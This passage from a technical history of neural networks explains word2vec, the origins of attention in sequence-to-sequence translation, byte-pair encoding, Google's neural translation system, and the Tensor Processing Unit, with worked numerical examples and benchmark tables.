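where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a score into the probability that a pair is real. If the score for "Paris" and "France" is 0, that probability is 0.5, and the program moves the two vectors towards each other. It moves the vector for "Paris" away from those of the random words. Each step touches only a handful of words, in a vocabulary that had 692,000 in some of their experiments.

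Word2vec became famous for solving analogies by arithmetic. If you take the vector for "biggest", subtract "big" and add "small", the nearest remaining word should be "smallest". The first paper tested this on 19,544 questions and accepted only exact answers. With the same 320 million words of training text and vectors of the same length, the results were:

| Model | Meaning (e.g. capitals, currencies) | Grammar (e.g. plurals, tenses) |
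|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 9% | 36% |
| Bengio-style network | 23% | 53% |
| Word2vec, averaging | 24% | 64% |
| Word2vec, skip-gram | 55% | 59% |

Trained on six billion words and with longer vectors, skip-gram got 65.6% overall. Given that "Japan" goes with "sushi", one model paired "Germany" with "bratwurst" but wrongly paired "France" with "tapas". The search skipped the three words in the question, which makes the task easier because the sum of the vectors often lands near one of them.

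Skip-gram produced good vectors but was a weaker language model than recurrent networks. On a test of filling in the missing word in a sentence, it scored 48%, compared with 55.4% for recurrent networks. Combining the two raised the score to 58.9%, so the vectors contained information that the recurrent networks lacked.

### Levy and Goldberg's result

In 2014 Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that skip-gram with negative sampling is a form of matrix factorization. The matrix is a table with a row for each starting word, a column for each neighboring word, and a number in each cell that measures how strongly the two go together. Word2vec never builds this table, but its vectors approximate the numbers in it, just as Netflix contestants' vectors approximated the ratings.

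To see why, suppose "Paris" and "France" occur together 100 times in the text, and would occur together twice if words were scattered at random. With five false pairs for every real one, the program sees this pair about 100 times as real and 5 × 2 = 10 times as false. Its best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is therefore 100/110. The score $x$ that gives $\sigma(x)$ = 100/110 is ln(100/10), or about 2.3. In general, for a word $w$ and a neighbor $c$, the ideal score is

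$$v'_c \cdot v_w = \ln \frac{\text{actual count of } (w,c)}{\text{count expected by chance}} - \ln k$$

Statisticians call the first term on the right the pointwise mutual information. Each cell of the hidden table contains that value minus a constant.

The equation holds exactly only under certain conditions. The vectors must be long enough for every pair to reach its own ideal score. A vocabulary of 692,000 words has about 479 billion pairs, but vectors of 300 numbers give the program only about 415 million numbers to adjust. It therefore can't fit every pair exactly, and it fits common pairs more closely than rare ones. Pairs that never occur together have an ideal score of minus infinity, which no vectors can reach. The formula also assumes that random words are drawn in proportion to their frequency in the text. Mikolov and colleagues got better results by drawing rare words somewhat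 more often, which changes the values in the table. The derivation also doesn't cover the tree version, which produced their best score on analogies between phrases, 72%.

Levy and Goldberg also built a table of this kind and factorized it directly with SVD. The resulting vectors worked about as well as word2vec's for judging which words are similar, but worse for solving analogies. They suspected that word2vec's extra weight on common pairs explained the difference.

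### Did word2vec come from recommenders?

Neither word2vec paper cites the Netflix Prize or any work on recommender systems, so the citations give no sign that Google's researchers borrowed the shared mathematics from the Netflix contestants. The second paper traces word vectors to a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, and then to Bengio's language model. The first describes its design as a direct extension of Mikolov's earlier work, beginning with a 2007 master's thesis on speech recognition in Czech. That work learned word vectors with a simple network, then used them to train a full language model.

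The best candidate for a link is Andriy Mnih. The Toronto team, ML@UToronto, lists Mnih on its page as an author of three papers on predicting ratings, including the one on RBMs. Mnih and Hinton also presented new neural language models at the 2007 conference where that paper appeared. Both word2vec papers cite Mnih's later language models, and negative sampling simplifies a training method that Mnih and Yee Whye Teh had applied to language in 2012. So someone who knew matrix factorization well did influence word2vec. But two statisticians, Michael Gutmann and Aapo Hyvärinen, developed that training method, and Google's team cited its use in language models.

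Independent discovery fits this evidence better than one field taking the idea of learned vectors from the other. Both fields also drew on an earlier method, SVD. Koren and colleagues credit it to document search, and Mikolov and colleagues mention its use on text as an alternative that neural word vectors had outperformed. If anything, researchers working on film recommendation first borrowed from work on text, and YouTube's engineers did so again when they modelled part of their recommender on a word-vector model.

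## Sequence-to-sequence translation and attention, 2014

Word2vec produced a vector for each word, but a translation system has to handle whole sentences, including word order. In 2014 researchers at the University of Montreal and at Google built pairs of neural networks in which one read a sentence and the other wrote its translation. The Montreal group then added attention, which lets the second network draw on every word of the source sentence as it writes. The transformer's use of attention came from this work.

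### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

Bengio's 2003 language model looked at a fixed number of previous words. A recurrent network has no such limit. It reads one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, as its memory. At each step it combines the vector of the new word, $x_t$, with the old state, $h_{t-1}$:

$$h_t = \sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1})$$

$W$ and $U$ are tables of learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The weights are the same at every step, so the network can process a sentence of any length. In "the keys that the caretaker left in the kitchen are missing", the state could carry the information that "keys" is plural to the verb "are".

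Plain recurrent networks rarely learn to do this over long distances. To correct the weights, the training program has to trace an error back through every step between the mistake and the earlier word the network should have used. If each step halves the error signal, about a millionth is left after 20 steps, and the program hardly changes how the network treats that word.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a remedy in 1997, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It adds gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network calculates at each step to control what its memory keeps, takes in and passes on. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, designed a simpler version with two gates. The more important one, $z$, sets how much of each number in the old state survives:

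$$h_t = z\,h_{t-1} + (1-z)\,\tilde{h}_t$$

Here $\tilde{h}_t$ is a proposed new value, and the other gate controls how much the old state influences that proposal. If $z$ stays at 0.99, about 82% of the original value remains after 20 steps, but if $z$ drops to 0, the network replaces the value at once. Cho and colleagues got no meaningful results from an ordinary recurrent unit without gates.

### The encoder-decoder

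The same Montreal paper joined two recurrent networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the source phrase and summarizes it in its final state, a vector of 1,000 numbers. The decoder starts from that summary and generates the translation word by word until it produces an end marker. Training adjusts both networks together, so the encoder learns to keep the information the decoder uses.

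Cho and colleagues used these networks to score the entries in the phrase table of Moses, an open-source phrase-based translator, but not yet to translate whole sentences. This raised Moses's BLEU score on an English-to-French test from 33.3 to 33.9, and adding a neural language model as well raised it to 34.6.

At Google, Sutskever and colleagues had the networks do the entire translation. Their encoder and decoder were LSTMs with four layers of 1,000 units each, and the encoder passed 8,000 numbers to the decoder regardless of sentence length. Only 64 million of the system's 384 million parameters were in the recurrent connections. The other 320 million were in the word vectors and the final softmax, which used 1,000 numbers for each of 160,000 English words and 2,000 for each of 80,000 French ones.

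The team found, surprisingly, that the system worked much better if it read the English sentence backwards. Suppose the English words a, b, c correspond to the French words α, β, γ. In the normal order, a b c α β γ, each English word is three steps from its translation. In the order c b a α β γ, the distances are one, three and five. The average is still three, but training can now start with the easy connection between a and α. Reversal raised the BLEU score of a single network from about 26 to 30.6. Sutskever and colleagues offered the shorter distances as a likely explanation but said it was incomplete.

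One GPU could process about 1,700 words a second, which was too slow. The team gave each of the four layers its own GPU and divided the softmax among four more. This raised the speed to 6,300 words a second, less than a fourfold gain from eight times the hardware. In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Sutskever said that dividing the network by layers had been unwise in hindsight. He also summarized the project as three ingredients: a model that predicts text one word at a time, a large network and a large dataset.

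A single Google network scored below Moses, and the paper's 34.8 came from combining the predictions of five. The highest score, 36.5, came from combining the networks with the older phrase-based method. A phrase-based system produced 1,000 candidate translations for each sentence, and the five networks re-ranked them.

Several people had similar ideas at about this time. Sutskever and colleagues credited Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom with the first system to turn a whole sentence into a vector and back, in 2013. Tomáš Mikolov, a creator of word2vec, has since claimed that he thought of running a neural language model over pairs of sentences before he joined Google Brain, and that he mentioned the idea to Sutskever and Le, who did not acknowledge it.

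### The trouble with long sentences

In a second paper, *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) tested their encoder-decoder as a translator on its own. The model scored 21.0 on sentences of 10 to 20 words but only 13.9 on the whole test. Moses scored 32.0 and 33.3, so it did not have the same trouble with length.

Some of the long translations were fluent but had little to do with the original. One English sentence was about how a state could guarantee access to licensed marijuana while banning cannabis businesses near schools and playgrounds. The French translation was about balancing the rights of the child within the limits of a blood-collection business. Cho and colleagues suspected that a fixed-length vector was too small to encode a long, complicated sentence, and that the network therefore dropped some topics to keep others.

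Google's results cast doubt on this explanation. Its LSTM lost no quality on sentences of up to 35 words and only a little on the longest ones. Sutskever and colleagues suspected that reversing the source sentences would help Montreal's networks too. Google's vector was also eight times as long as Montreal's. Montreal had trained its networks only on sentences of up to 30 words, which may explain some of their failures on longer ones.

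The Montreal group tried two remedies: segmentation and attention. In *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation using Automatic Segmentation*, Pouget-Abadie, Bahdanau and colleagues (2014) cut long sentences into pieces and translated each piece separately. Translation quality then held up on sentences longer than 30 words, but it suffered when the program cut a sentence in the wrong place.

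### How attention works

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) replaced the single vector for the whole source sentence with a vector for each word, called an annotation. One recurrent network reads the sentence forwards and another reads it backwards, and a word's annotation joins their two states at that word. Each annotation therefore contains information about the whole sentence, with most emphasis on nearby words.

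Before writing each word, the decoder calculates how relevant every annotation is. For the $i$-th word of the translation and the $j$-th word of the source, the alignment score is

$$e_{ij} = v \cdot \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j)$$

where $s_{i-1}$ is the decoder's current state, $h_j$ is the annotation, and $v$, $W$ and $U$ are learned. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A softmax turns the scores into weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the weighted average of the annotations is the context vector $c_i$:

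$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

Suppose the system is translating "the black cat" and has written "le". Let the decoder's state be (1, 1) and $v$ be (2, 2), and let $W$ and $U$ leave vectors unchanged, so that the program simply adds the state to each annotation. (All these numbers are invented, and the real annotations had 2,000 numbers each.)

| Source word | Annotation | State + annotation | Score | Weight |
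|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | 1.93 | 0.107 |
| black | (−1, 2) | (0, 3) | 1.99 | 0.113 |
| cat | (2, 1) | (3, 2) | 3.92 | 0.780 |

The context vector is 0.107 × (1, −1) + 0.113 × (−1, 2) + 0.780 × (2, 1), or about (1.55, 0.90). This is close to the annotation for "cat", so the decoder can use it to produce "chat". The decoder's state then changes, and the program recalculates all three weights. In a well-trained system, most of the weight should now go to "black", so that the next word is "noir".

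IBM's 1990 translator had also learned which words matched without anyone marking the matches. In the Montreal system, the network computes the weights, so gradient descent trains them along with everything else. Spreading the weight over several words also helps. To translate "the" in "the man" into French, a system needs the word "man" to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'". Bahdanau and colleagues found that their network put weight on both words and correctly wrote "l'homme".

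The drawback is that a 40-word sentence with a 40-word translation needs 1,600 scores. Bahdanau and colleagues considered this acceptable for translation, where most sentences have 15 to 40 words, but warned that it might limit the method's use on other tasks.

In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024, Bahdanau described how the idea arose. Bahdanau had come to Bengio's laboratory as an intern and doubted that one vector could hold a sentence. Bahdanau first planned to use two cursors, one moving through the source and one through the translation, but this was too complicated to build in the five weeks left of the internship. A simpler version that moved both cursors forward in step worked to some extent. Bahdanau then thought of letting the decoder learn where to look in the source. This idea came partly from translation exercises at school, in which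 a pupil's eyes go back and forth between two texts. Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper, which mostly calls the system RNNsearch.

Alex Graves had published a precedent in 2013, a network that produced handwriting from typed text and learned which character to focus on as it wrote. Its focus could only move forwards, which suits handwriting but not translation, where the order of words often changes. Both the Montreal and the Google papers cite Graves's work.

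### Results by sentence length

Bahdanau and colleagues trained systems with and without attention on the same data, once with sentences of up to 30 words and once with sentences of up to 50. Each system's vocabulary was limited to the 30,000 most common words in each language, so the last column gives scores for sentences without unknown words.

| System | BLEU, all sentences | BLEU, no unknown words |
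|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector, up to 30 words | 13.9 | 24.2 |
| Attention, up to 30 words | 21.5 | 31.4 |
| Fixed vector, up to 50 words | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| Attention, up to 50 words | 26.8 | 34.2 |
| Same, with longer training | 28.5 | 36.2 |
| Moses | 33.3 | 35.6 |

Attention added between seven and nine points. The fixed-vector systems got much worse as sentences got longer, while the attention system trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline even at 50 words or more. Training on longer sentences also helped, but less than attention did. The attention system trained only on short sentences still beat the fixed-vector system trained on longer ones. In one test sentence, a doctor could admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The fixed-vector system translated this as "based on his state of health", while the attention system translated it correctly.

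On all sentences, Moses still scored almost five points higher than the attention system. It had a much larger vocabulary and an extra 418 million words of French for its language model. The attention system's slightly higher score in the last column shows that rare words were now its main weakness.

### Dot products

Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, helped to show that attention was useful even when the network read the source sentence backwards. Their baseline at Stanford closely resembled Google's system, with four LSTM layers of 1,000 units and reversed source sentences. They also used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. This baseline scored 14.0 on English to German. Adding attention over the whole source sentence raised the score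 to 16.8, and quality no longer fell as sentences got longer.

Two further changes brought the score to 19.0, a total gain of five points. First, the decoder received each step's attention result as input to the next step, which gave it a record of what it had already covered. Second, the model predicted a position in the source and looked only at the ten words on either side of it. Attention also helped with names. Without it, the system translated "Miranda Kerr" as the plausible but wrong "Lucas Miranda".

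The paper also tried simpler ways to calculate the alignment score. The simplest is the dot product, which multiplies the decoder's state and the source word's vector in the same way as the Netflix contestants multiplied users' and films' vectors:

$$\text{score}(h_t, \bar{h}_s) = h_t \cdot \bar{h}_s$$

For "the black cat", with the same invented vectors as before, the scores are 0, 1 and 3, and the weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The rule has no parameters to learn, and a GPU can calculate many dot products at once.

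The dot product had a modest effect on quality. When the system attended to the whole sentence, the dot product scored 18.6. A version with an extra table of learned weights between the two vectors scored 17.3, and one that ignored the content of the source words scored 18.1. With the 20-word window, the version with extra weights scored 19.0 and the dot product scored 18.0. In German-to-English translation, introducing the dot product and dropout together added 2.7 points, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A rule similar to Bahdanau's did badly, though Luong and colleagues thought their own simplification of it might be the reason.

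The transformer later used a scaled version of the dot product. Luong and colleagues cite no work on recommender systems, so nothing suggests that they took the dot product from the Netflix contestants.

### Byte-pair encoding

To deal with rare words, some translation systems copied unknown words unchanged or looked them up in a dictionary. Copying works for many names but fails when the two languages use different alphabets. It also helps little with German, which forms new words by joining old ones. "Health research institutes" is a single word in German, "Gesundheitsforschungsinstitute", but a word-based system translated the phrase as "Forschungsinstitute", which means only "research institutes".

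In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015), Sennrich, Haddow and Birch split rare words into pieces using byte-pair encoding, which Philip Gage had published in 1994 as a way to compress files. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring symbols into a new symbol.

Their example has four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". Suppose these occur 5, 2, 6 and 3 times, and let a dot mark the end of a word. The first four merges are:

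| Merge | Count | "newer" becomes | "low" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| r + · | 9 | n e w e r· | l o w · |
| e + r· | 9 | n e w er· | l o w · |
| l + o | 7 | n e w er· | lo w · |
| lo + w | 7 | n e w er· | low · |

The word "lower" does not appear in the training text. The same merges split it into "low" and "er·", both of which the network was trained on. At worst, the program splits a word into single letters.

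The number of merges sets the size of the vocabulary. The German training text had 1.75 million different words. Byte-pair encoding reduced these to 63,000 symbols and made the text only 12% longer. Splitting the text into single characters would have required only 3,000 symbols, but it would have made the text five and a half times as long, and recurrent networks perform poorly on long sequences.

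Byte-pair encoding raised the BLEU score over a system with a back-off dictionary by 1.3 points on English to Russian and 0.5 points on English to German. Splitting rare words into two-letter pieces produced a larger German gain of 1.1 points. Rare words made up only about a tenth of the test, but they often carry the main information in a sentence, so Sennrich and colleagues thought BLEU understated the benefit. Byte-pair encoding still made mistakes, such as translating "asinine situation" as "Asinin-Situation", which is not a German word. GPT models later used a variant of byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens.

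### Who did the work and who paid

A university group developed attention with mostly public money. Bahdanau was a student at Jacobs University in Bremen, and Cho and Bengio were in Montreal. They thank Canada's science and engineering research council, the Canada Research Chairs program, the research institute CIFAR and two public computing networks. Bahdanau also thanks the company Planet Intelligent Systems. Their best system trained for 252 hours on one GPU. If Google's five networks each trained for ten days on eight GPUs, they would have needed roughly 40 times as much GPU time in total.

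Google's system also depended on public research. It was trained on a selection of sentences that Holger Schwenk's group at the University of Le Mans had prepared and put online. The group had also posted the phrase-based translations that Google's networks re-ranked. Schwenk and a colleague co-wrote Montreal's first encoder-decoder paper, and the European Commission and DARPA funded their share of that work. This gives some support to Ng's argument about military money, although the attention paper lists no military sponsor.

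At Stanford, Luong and colleagues received a gift from Bloomberg and donated GPUs from NVIDIA. Sennrich and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh had support from the European Union, worked in cooperation with Samsung's research institute in Poland, and ran their experiments on software that the Montreal group had released. None of these university groups needed a firm of Google's size to develop their methods, though Google later added attention to its public translation service.

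Montreal published its encoder-decoder in June 2014, three months before Google's paper, and its attention paper came out in the same month as Google's. Later awards have blurred this order. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards* (Belgrave, Fan and colleagues, 2024) praised Google's paper as the work that "set the encoder-decoder architecture" and inspired later attention-based improvements. ICLR (2025), the conference that had accepted the attention paper, named it runner-up for its own ten-year award.

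## Google's neural translation service and the chip built to run neural networks

Google's researchers had a competitive neural translator in 2014, but the public Google Translate kept using phrase-based translation until late 2016. To replace the phrase-based system, Google needed software that could train large networks on many machines and hardware that could run them cheaply for the public. It first developed the software for speech and images, and it designed the hardware because of a forecast about voice search.

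### Google Brain and DistBelief

Andrew Ng, Greg Corrado and Jeff Dean started Google Brain in 2011. Dean had written an undergraduate thesis in 1990 on training neural networks with a 32-processor computer. He told Patel that networks turned out to need about a million times more computing power to solve real problems. In the Latent Space podcast interview *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Dean describes reviving the thesis's two ways of dividing the work among processors once computers were fast enough.

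Google's data centers had no GPUs at the time, so the team had to make thousands of ordinary processors work together. *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (Dean, Corrado and colleagues, 2012) described DistBelief, the software the team wrote for this. One of its methods, model parallelism, divides the network among machines. Each machine holds some of the units, and two machines exchange results only where their units are connected. This communication takes time, so extra machines soon stop helping a small network. A speech network with 42 million parameters ran fastest on eight machines, but that was only 2.2 times faster than on one.

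The other method, data parallelism, trains several copies of the network on different examples. A group of machines called the parameter server holds the current parameters. Each copy fetches them, calculates corrections from a small batch of examples, and sends the corrections back without waiting for the other copies. Suppose a parameter is 0.50 when two copies fetch it. The first sends a change of −0.02, which makes it 0.48. The second then sends +0.01, which it calculated for the old value, and the server still applies it, giving 0.49. Dean and colleagues had little theory showing that out-of-date corrections were safe, but the method worked well in practice. It also meant that one broken machine no longer held up all the others. A cluster trained the speech network in less than a tenth of the time a GPU needed to reach the same accuracy.

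The best-known test of DistBelief used pictures from YouTube. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, took one frame from each of 10 million videos and trained a network with a billion parameters to encode each picture and then reconstruct it. One copy of the network filled 169 machines, and five copies trained at once. The whole job took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. (Dean remembered 2,000 machines when talking to Patel, but the same number of cores.)

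Some units learned to respond to particular things, even though nobody had labeled the pictures. The best unit for faces distinguished them from other objects with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. Another responded to cat faces. When the team removed pictures containing faces from the training set, accuracy on faces fell to 72.5%, about what a simple filter could achieve. After further training on labeled photographs in 22,000 categories, the network classified 15.8% of photographs correctly, a relative improvement of 70% over the previous best result. Dean took this as a sign that Google should keep building bigger networks. The unlabeled pictures came from YouTube, but the work had nothing to do with predicting what people would watch.

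*TensorFlow* (Dean and Monga, 2015) credits DistBelief with improving speech recognition in the Google app by 25% and making image search possible in Google Photos. Teams working on Search, advertising, Maps, Translate and YouTube also used it. Google Research's *Computer Systems for Machine Learning* reports that hundreds of teams used DistBelief, but that it was inflexible and outsiders could not use it to reproduce Google's results. Google replaced it with the more flexible TensorFlow, which it released to the public in November 2015.

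### Google Neural Machine Translation

The translation team started using TensorFlow in September 2015. It expected to need three years to launch a neural service but took 13.5 months, according to the slides for a Google talk, *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) announced the system on September 27, 2016, starting with Chinese to English. Eight languages followed in November. *The Great A.I. Awakening* (Lewis-Kraus, 2016) describes how a professor in Tokyo learned of the sudden improvement from many posts on social media.

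Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, described the new system, GNMT. It was an encoder-decoder with attention, like Montreal's, but much deeper, with eight LSTM layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder. Ordinary stacks of LSTMs had worked well with four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight. The likely reason is that the error signal fades or explodes on its way down through the layers, much as it does over a long sentence. GNMT's remedy was the residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. If $x_i$ is the output of layer $i$, then

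$$x_i = x_{i-1} + \text{LSTM}_i(x_{i-1})$$

If a number enters a layer as 0.8 and the LSTM produces 0.1, the next layer receives their sum, 0.9. Each layer has to learn only what to change, and the addition gives the error signal a direct route back to the lower layers.

GNMT also used its attention weights to choose between candidate translations. Neural translators sometimes left out part of a sentence, so the program added up the attention each source word had received and penalized translations in which any word's total was low. A word with a total of 0.1 lowered the translation's score by 0.46 (0.2 × ln 0.1 = −0.46). A second correction stopped the program from favoring short translations, whose probabilities are higher because they are products of fewer numbers. The two corrections raised the BLEU score on a development set from 30.3 to 31.4.

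To handle rare words, the team split text into word pieces, a method Google had developed for speech recognition in Japanese and Korean that resembles byte-pair encoding. For example, "Jet makers feud" becomes "J", "et", "makers", "fe" and "ud". Both languages share one vocabulary of 32,000 pieces, so a name splits the same way in each and the network can easily learn to copy it. On English to French, the system scored 38.95 with word pieces and 37.90 with whole words. With single characters it scored 38.01 but took five times as long per sentence as with word pieces.

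Training combined the two methods from DistBelief. The team ran 12 copies of the model at once, each spread over eight GPUs, and the copies sent their corrections to a shared set of parameters. Training the English-to-French model took about six days on these 96 GPUs. That was roughly 55 times the GPU time used for Montreal's best attention system, though the two teams used different GPUs.

### BLEU scores and the "60%" claim

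On the public tests, GNMT compared with the best phrase-based systems as follows:

| System | English to French | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 37.0 | 20.7 |
| GNMT, one network | 38.95 | 24.61 |
| GNMT, eight networks with extra training | 41.16 | 26.30 |

The lead over other neural translators was smaller. A rival group had already scored 40.4 on French with eight networks.

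The extra training in the last row rewarded the networks directly for matching the reference translations. For French, it raised the score of the eight networks from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating of the translations, on a scale of 0 to 6, went from 4.46 to 4.44. Wu and colleagues therefore left it out when they tested GNMT on Google's own data, which was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public collections.

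For those tests, people fluent in both languages compared GNMT with Google's phrase-based service and with human translators. They rated translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each direction.

| Direction | "Error reduction" | Phrase-based | GNMT | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 87% | 4.885 | 5.428 | 5.504 |
| French to English | 83% | 5.046 | 5.343 | 5.404 |
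| English to French | 64% | 4.932 | 5.295 | 5.496 |
| Spanish to English | 63% | 4.872 | 5.187 | 5.372 |
| Chinese to English | 60% | 3.694 | 4.263 | 4.636 |
| English to Chinese | 58% | 4.035 | 4.594 | 4.987 |

Google summarized these results by saying that GNMT reduced translation errors by 60%. But nobody counted errors. The percentage is the share of the gap between the old service and human translators that GNMT closed:

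$$\frac{\text{GNMT} - \text{phrase-based}}{\text{human} - \text{phrase-based}}$$

For Chinese to English, this is 0.569 ÷ 0.942, or 60%. The same improvement would close only 25% of the gap between the older system and a perfect score of 6. The raters' scores still show a clear improvement in all six directions, but the sentences they rated were isolated and fairly simple. Wu and colleagues left longer passages for future work.

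### The cost of serving millions of users

Google could train a translation model once and use it for months, but the total computation needed to run it grew with every sentence users submitted. For each word it produced, the decoder had to pass several candidate translations through eight layers and a softmax over 32,000 word pieces. Wu and colleagues timed one server on 6,003 sentences, first with its two CPUs alone, then with a GPU, and then with a Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip Google had designed itself.

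| Hardware | Total time | Sentences per second | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs only | 1,322 s | 4.5 | 31.20 |
| With one GPU | 3,028 s | 2.0 | 31.20 |
| With one TPU | 384 s | 15.6 | 31.21 |

The GPU was slowest partly because the program had to move data between it and the rest of the server after every word. To translate a hypothetical billion sentences a day, Google would need about 2,500 servers running nonstop with CPUs alone, or about 740 with a TPU in each.

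The TPU works best with 8-bit whole numbers, so the program had to round the model's weights. It divided each row of weights by the largest absolute value in the row, multiplied by 127 and rounded. The row (0.50, −0.20, 0.11) becomes (127, −51, 28), and converting −51 back gives −0.2008 instead of −0.20. Small errors like this can build up from word to word in an LSTM, so during training the team kept the network's memory values within limits that gradually narrowed from ±8 to ±1. As the table shows, rounding did not lower the BLEU score.

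### The Tensor Processing Unit

Google had considered special chips since 2006, but the few programs that could use them ran almost for free on spare capacity in its data centers. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google changed its mind in 2013, after forecasting that its speech recognition networks would require it to double its data centers if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google designed, built and deployed the TPU within 15 months. Dean told Patel that the team was not sure at first that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. The first TPU only ran networks that were already trained, and Google bought GPUs to train them.

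Most of a neural network's work is calculating weighted sums, and the TPU does this in a grid of 256 × 256 small multipliers, each holding one weight. A grid of four is enough to show how it works. Suppose a layer has two inputs, 3 and 2, and these weights:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First input: 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Second input: 2 | 5 | 2 |

1. The 3 enters the top row from the left. The first multiplier computes 3 × 1 = 3 and passes the result down.
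2. The 2 enters the bottom row. The multiplier there computes 2 × 5 = 10 and adds the 3 from above, which gives the first output, 13. Meanwhile the original 3 has moved right, where the next multiplier computes 3 × 4 = 12 and passes it down.
3. The 2 moves right. The last multiplier computes 2 × 2 = 4 and adds the 12, which gives the second output, 16.

Engineers call this arrangement a systolic array. In the full grid, the chip reads an input from memory once and uses it in 256 multiplications. This saves energy, because reading from a large memory takes far more power than arithmetic. Each of the grid's 65,536 multipliers can do one multiplication and one addition 700 million times a second, for a maximum of 92 trillion operations per second.

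Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six of Google's own programs. On average, weighted by how much Google used each type, the TPU ran them 29 times as fast as an Intel CPU from the same period and 15 times as fast as an NVIDIA K80 GPU. For the same electricity, a server with TPUs did 17 to 34 times as much work as a CPU server and 14 to 16 times as much as a GPU server. Excluding the host server's power raised the TPU's advantage over the CPU to between 41 and 83 times. But the CPU used more precise arithmetic than the TPU, and Jouppi and colleagues estimated that this advantage would fall to between 12 and 24 times if all the programs also used 8-bit numbers on the CPU.

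### Which products justified the chip?

Jouppi and colleagues reported how Google was using its TPUs in July 2016:

| Type of network | Share of TPUs | Programs they named | Trillions of operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 61% | RankBrain | 9.7 and 12.3 |
| LSTM | 29% | Part of GNMT | 2.8 and 3.7 |
| Convolutional network | 5% | Inception, AlphaGo | 14.1 and 86.0 |

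A multilayer perceptron is a stack of layers in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. RankBrain, one of the two multilayer perceptrons in the test, helped rank results in Google Search. A convolutional network applies the same weights to many small patches of an image or a game board.

Jouppi and colleagues gave no figures for individual products and did not name the second perceptron, so the table does not show how much of the 61% was ranking or how much of the 29% was translation. Ranking could account for most of the 61% or only a small part. Translation's share was at most 29% and probably much lower, because GNMT did not launch until two months after the count. One of the LSTM programs was already in development in 2014, before Google started the GNMT project, so another service probably used part of the 29%. Speech recognition is a plausible candidate, given the forecast.

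The forecast, which concerned speech, is better evidence of why Google built the chip. Ranking then added to the chips' workload, and translation gave Google another reason to use them. Google's services as a whole, not just translation, therefore justified the investment.

### Why LSTMs used parallel hardware poorly

An LSTM layer uses its state from one word to process the next, so it cannot start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, however many processors are free.

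In training, Google partly avoided this problem by giving each layer its own GPU, as it had in 2014, so the second layer could process the first word while the first layer processed the second word. If each layer takes one unit of time per word, eight layers can read a 40-word sentence in 47 units this way, compared with 320 on a single GPU. Adding more GPUs would do little to reduce the time for the same sentence further.

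The need to keep the GPUs busy also restricted the design. Montreal's attention system read each sentence in both directions, but GNMT did this only in its lowest encoder layer. If every layer had read both ways, each would have had to wait for the one below to finish the whole sentence, and only two GPUs could have worked at once. For the same reason, the decoder used its lowest layer to compute attention. If it had used the top layer, the lower layers would have had to wait for the top one to finish the previous word.

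Memory also limited the TPU's speed. The chip stores weights on separate memory chips and loads them into the grid. To reach full speed, it has to use each weight about 1,350 times per load. The two LSTM programs used each weight only 64 and 96 times, once for every input in a batch, so the grid spent about 60% of its time waiting for weights and the programs reached only 3 to 4% of the chip's maximum speed. Larger batches would have helped, but users would have had to wait while the system collected more requests, and one of the LSTM services had to respond within seven milliseconds.

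Recurrence was only part of the cause, since loading weights also took up much of the running time of the perceptrons, which are not recurrent. The faster convolutional network avoided this delay by using each weight at many positions in its input. An LSTM cannot do this for all the words of a sentence at once, because its state at each word depends on its state at the previous word.

A system must write a new translation one word at a time, because each word depends on the ones before it. But it has the whole source sentence from the start, and in training it also has the correct translation. Only the recurrent design forces it to process those words in order. If a network could process them all at once, a batch of 64 sentences of 40 words each would use every weight 2,560 times each time it was loaded, almost twice what the TPU needed to run at full speed.

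## Deep-learning recommenders at YouTube, Google Play and Facebook

YouTube's 2016 recommender ignored the order in which people had watched videos, so it didn't have to process them one after another as an LSTM would. It averaged the videos' vectors and passed the result through a few ordinary layers. Google Play and Facebook also used networks of this general kind. To handle millions of videos, YouTube's engineers borrowed a training method from translation research.

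### How YouTube picked its candidates

YouTube's previous system used matrix factorization. The first neural versions imitated it and took only a person's past watches as input. A network with no hidden layers performed about as well as the old system. Covington, Adams and Sargin thought the main advantage of a neural network was that it made it easy to add other information, such as searches, location and age.

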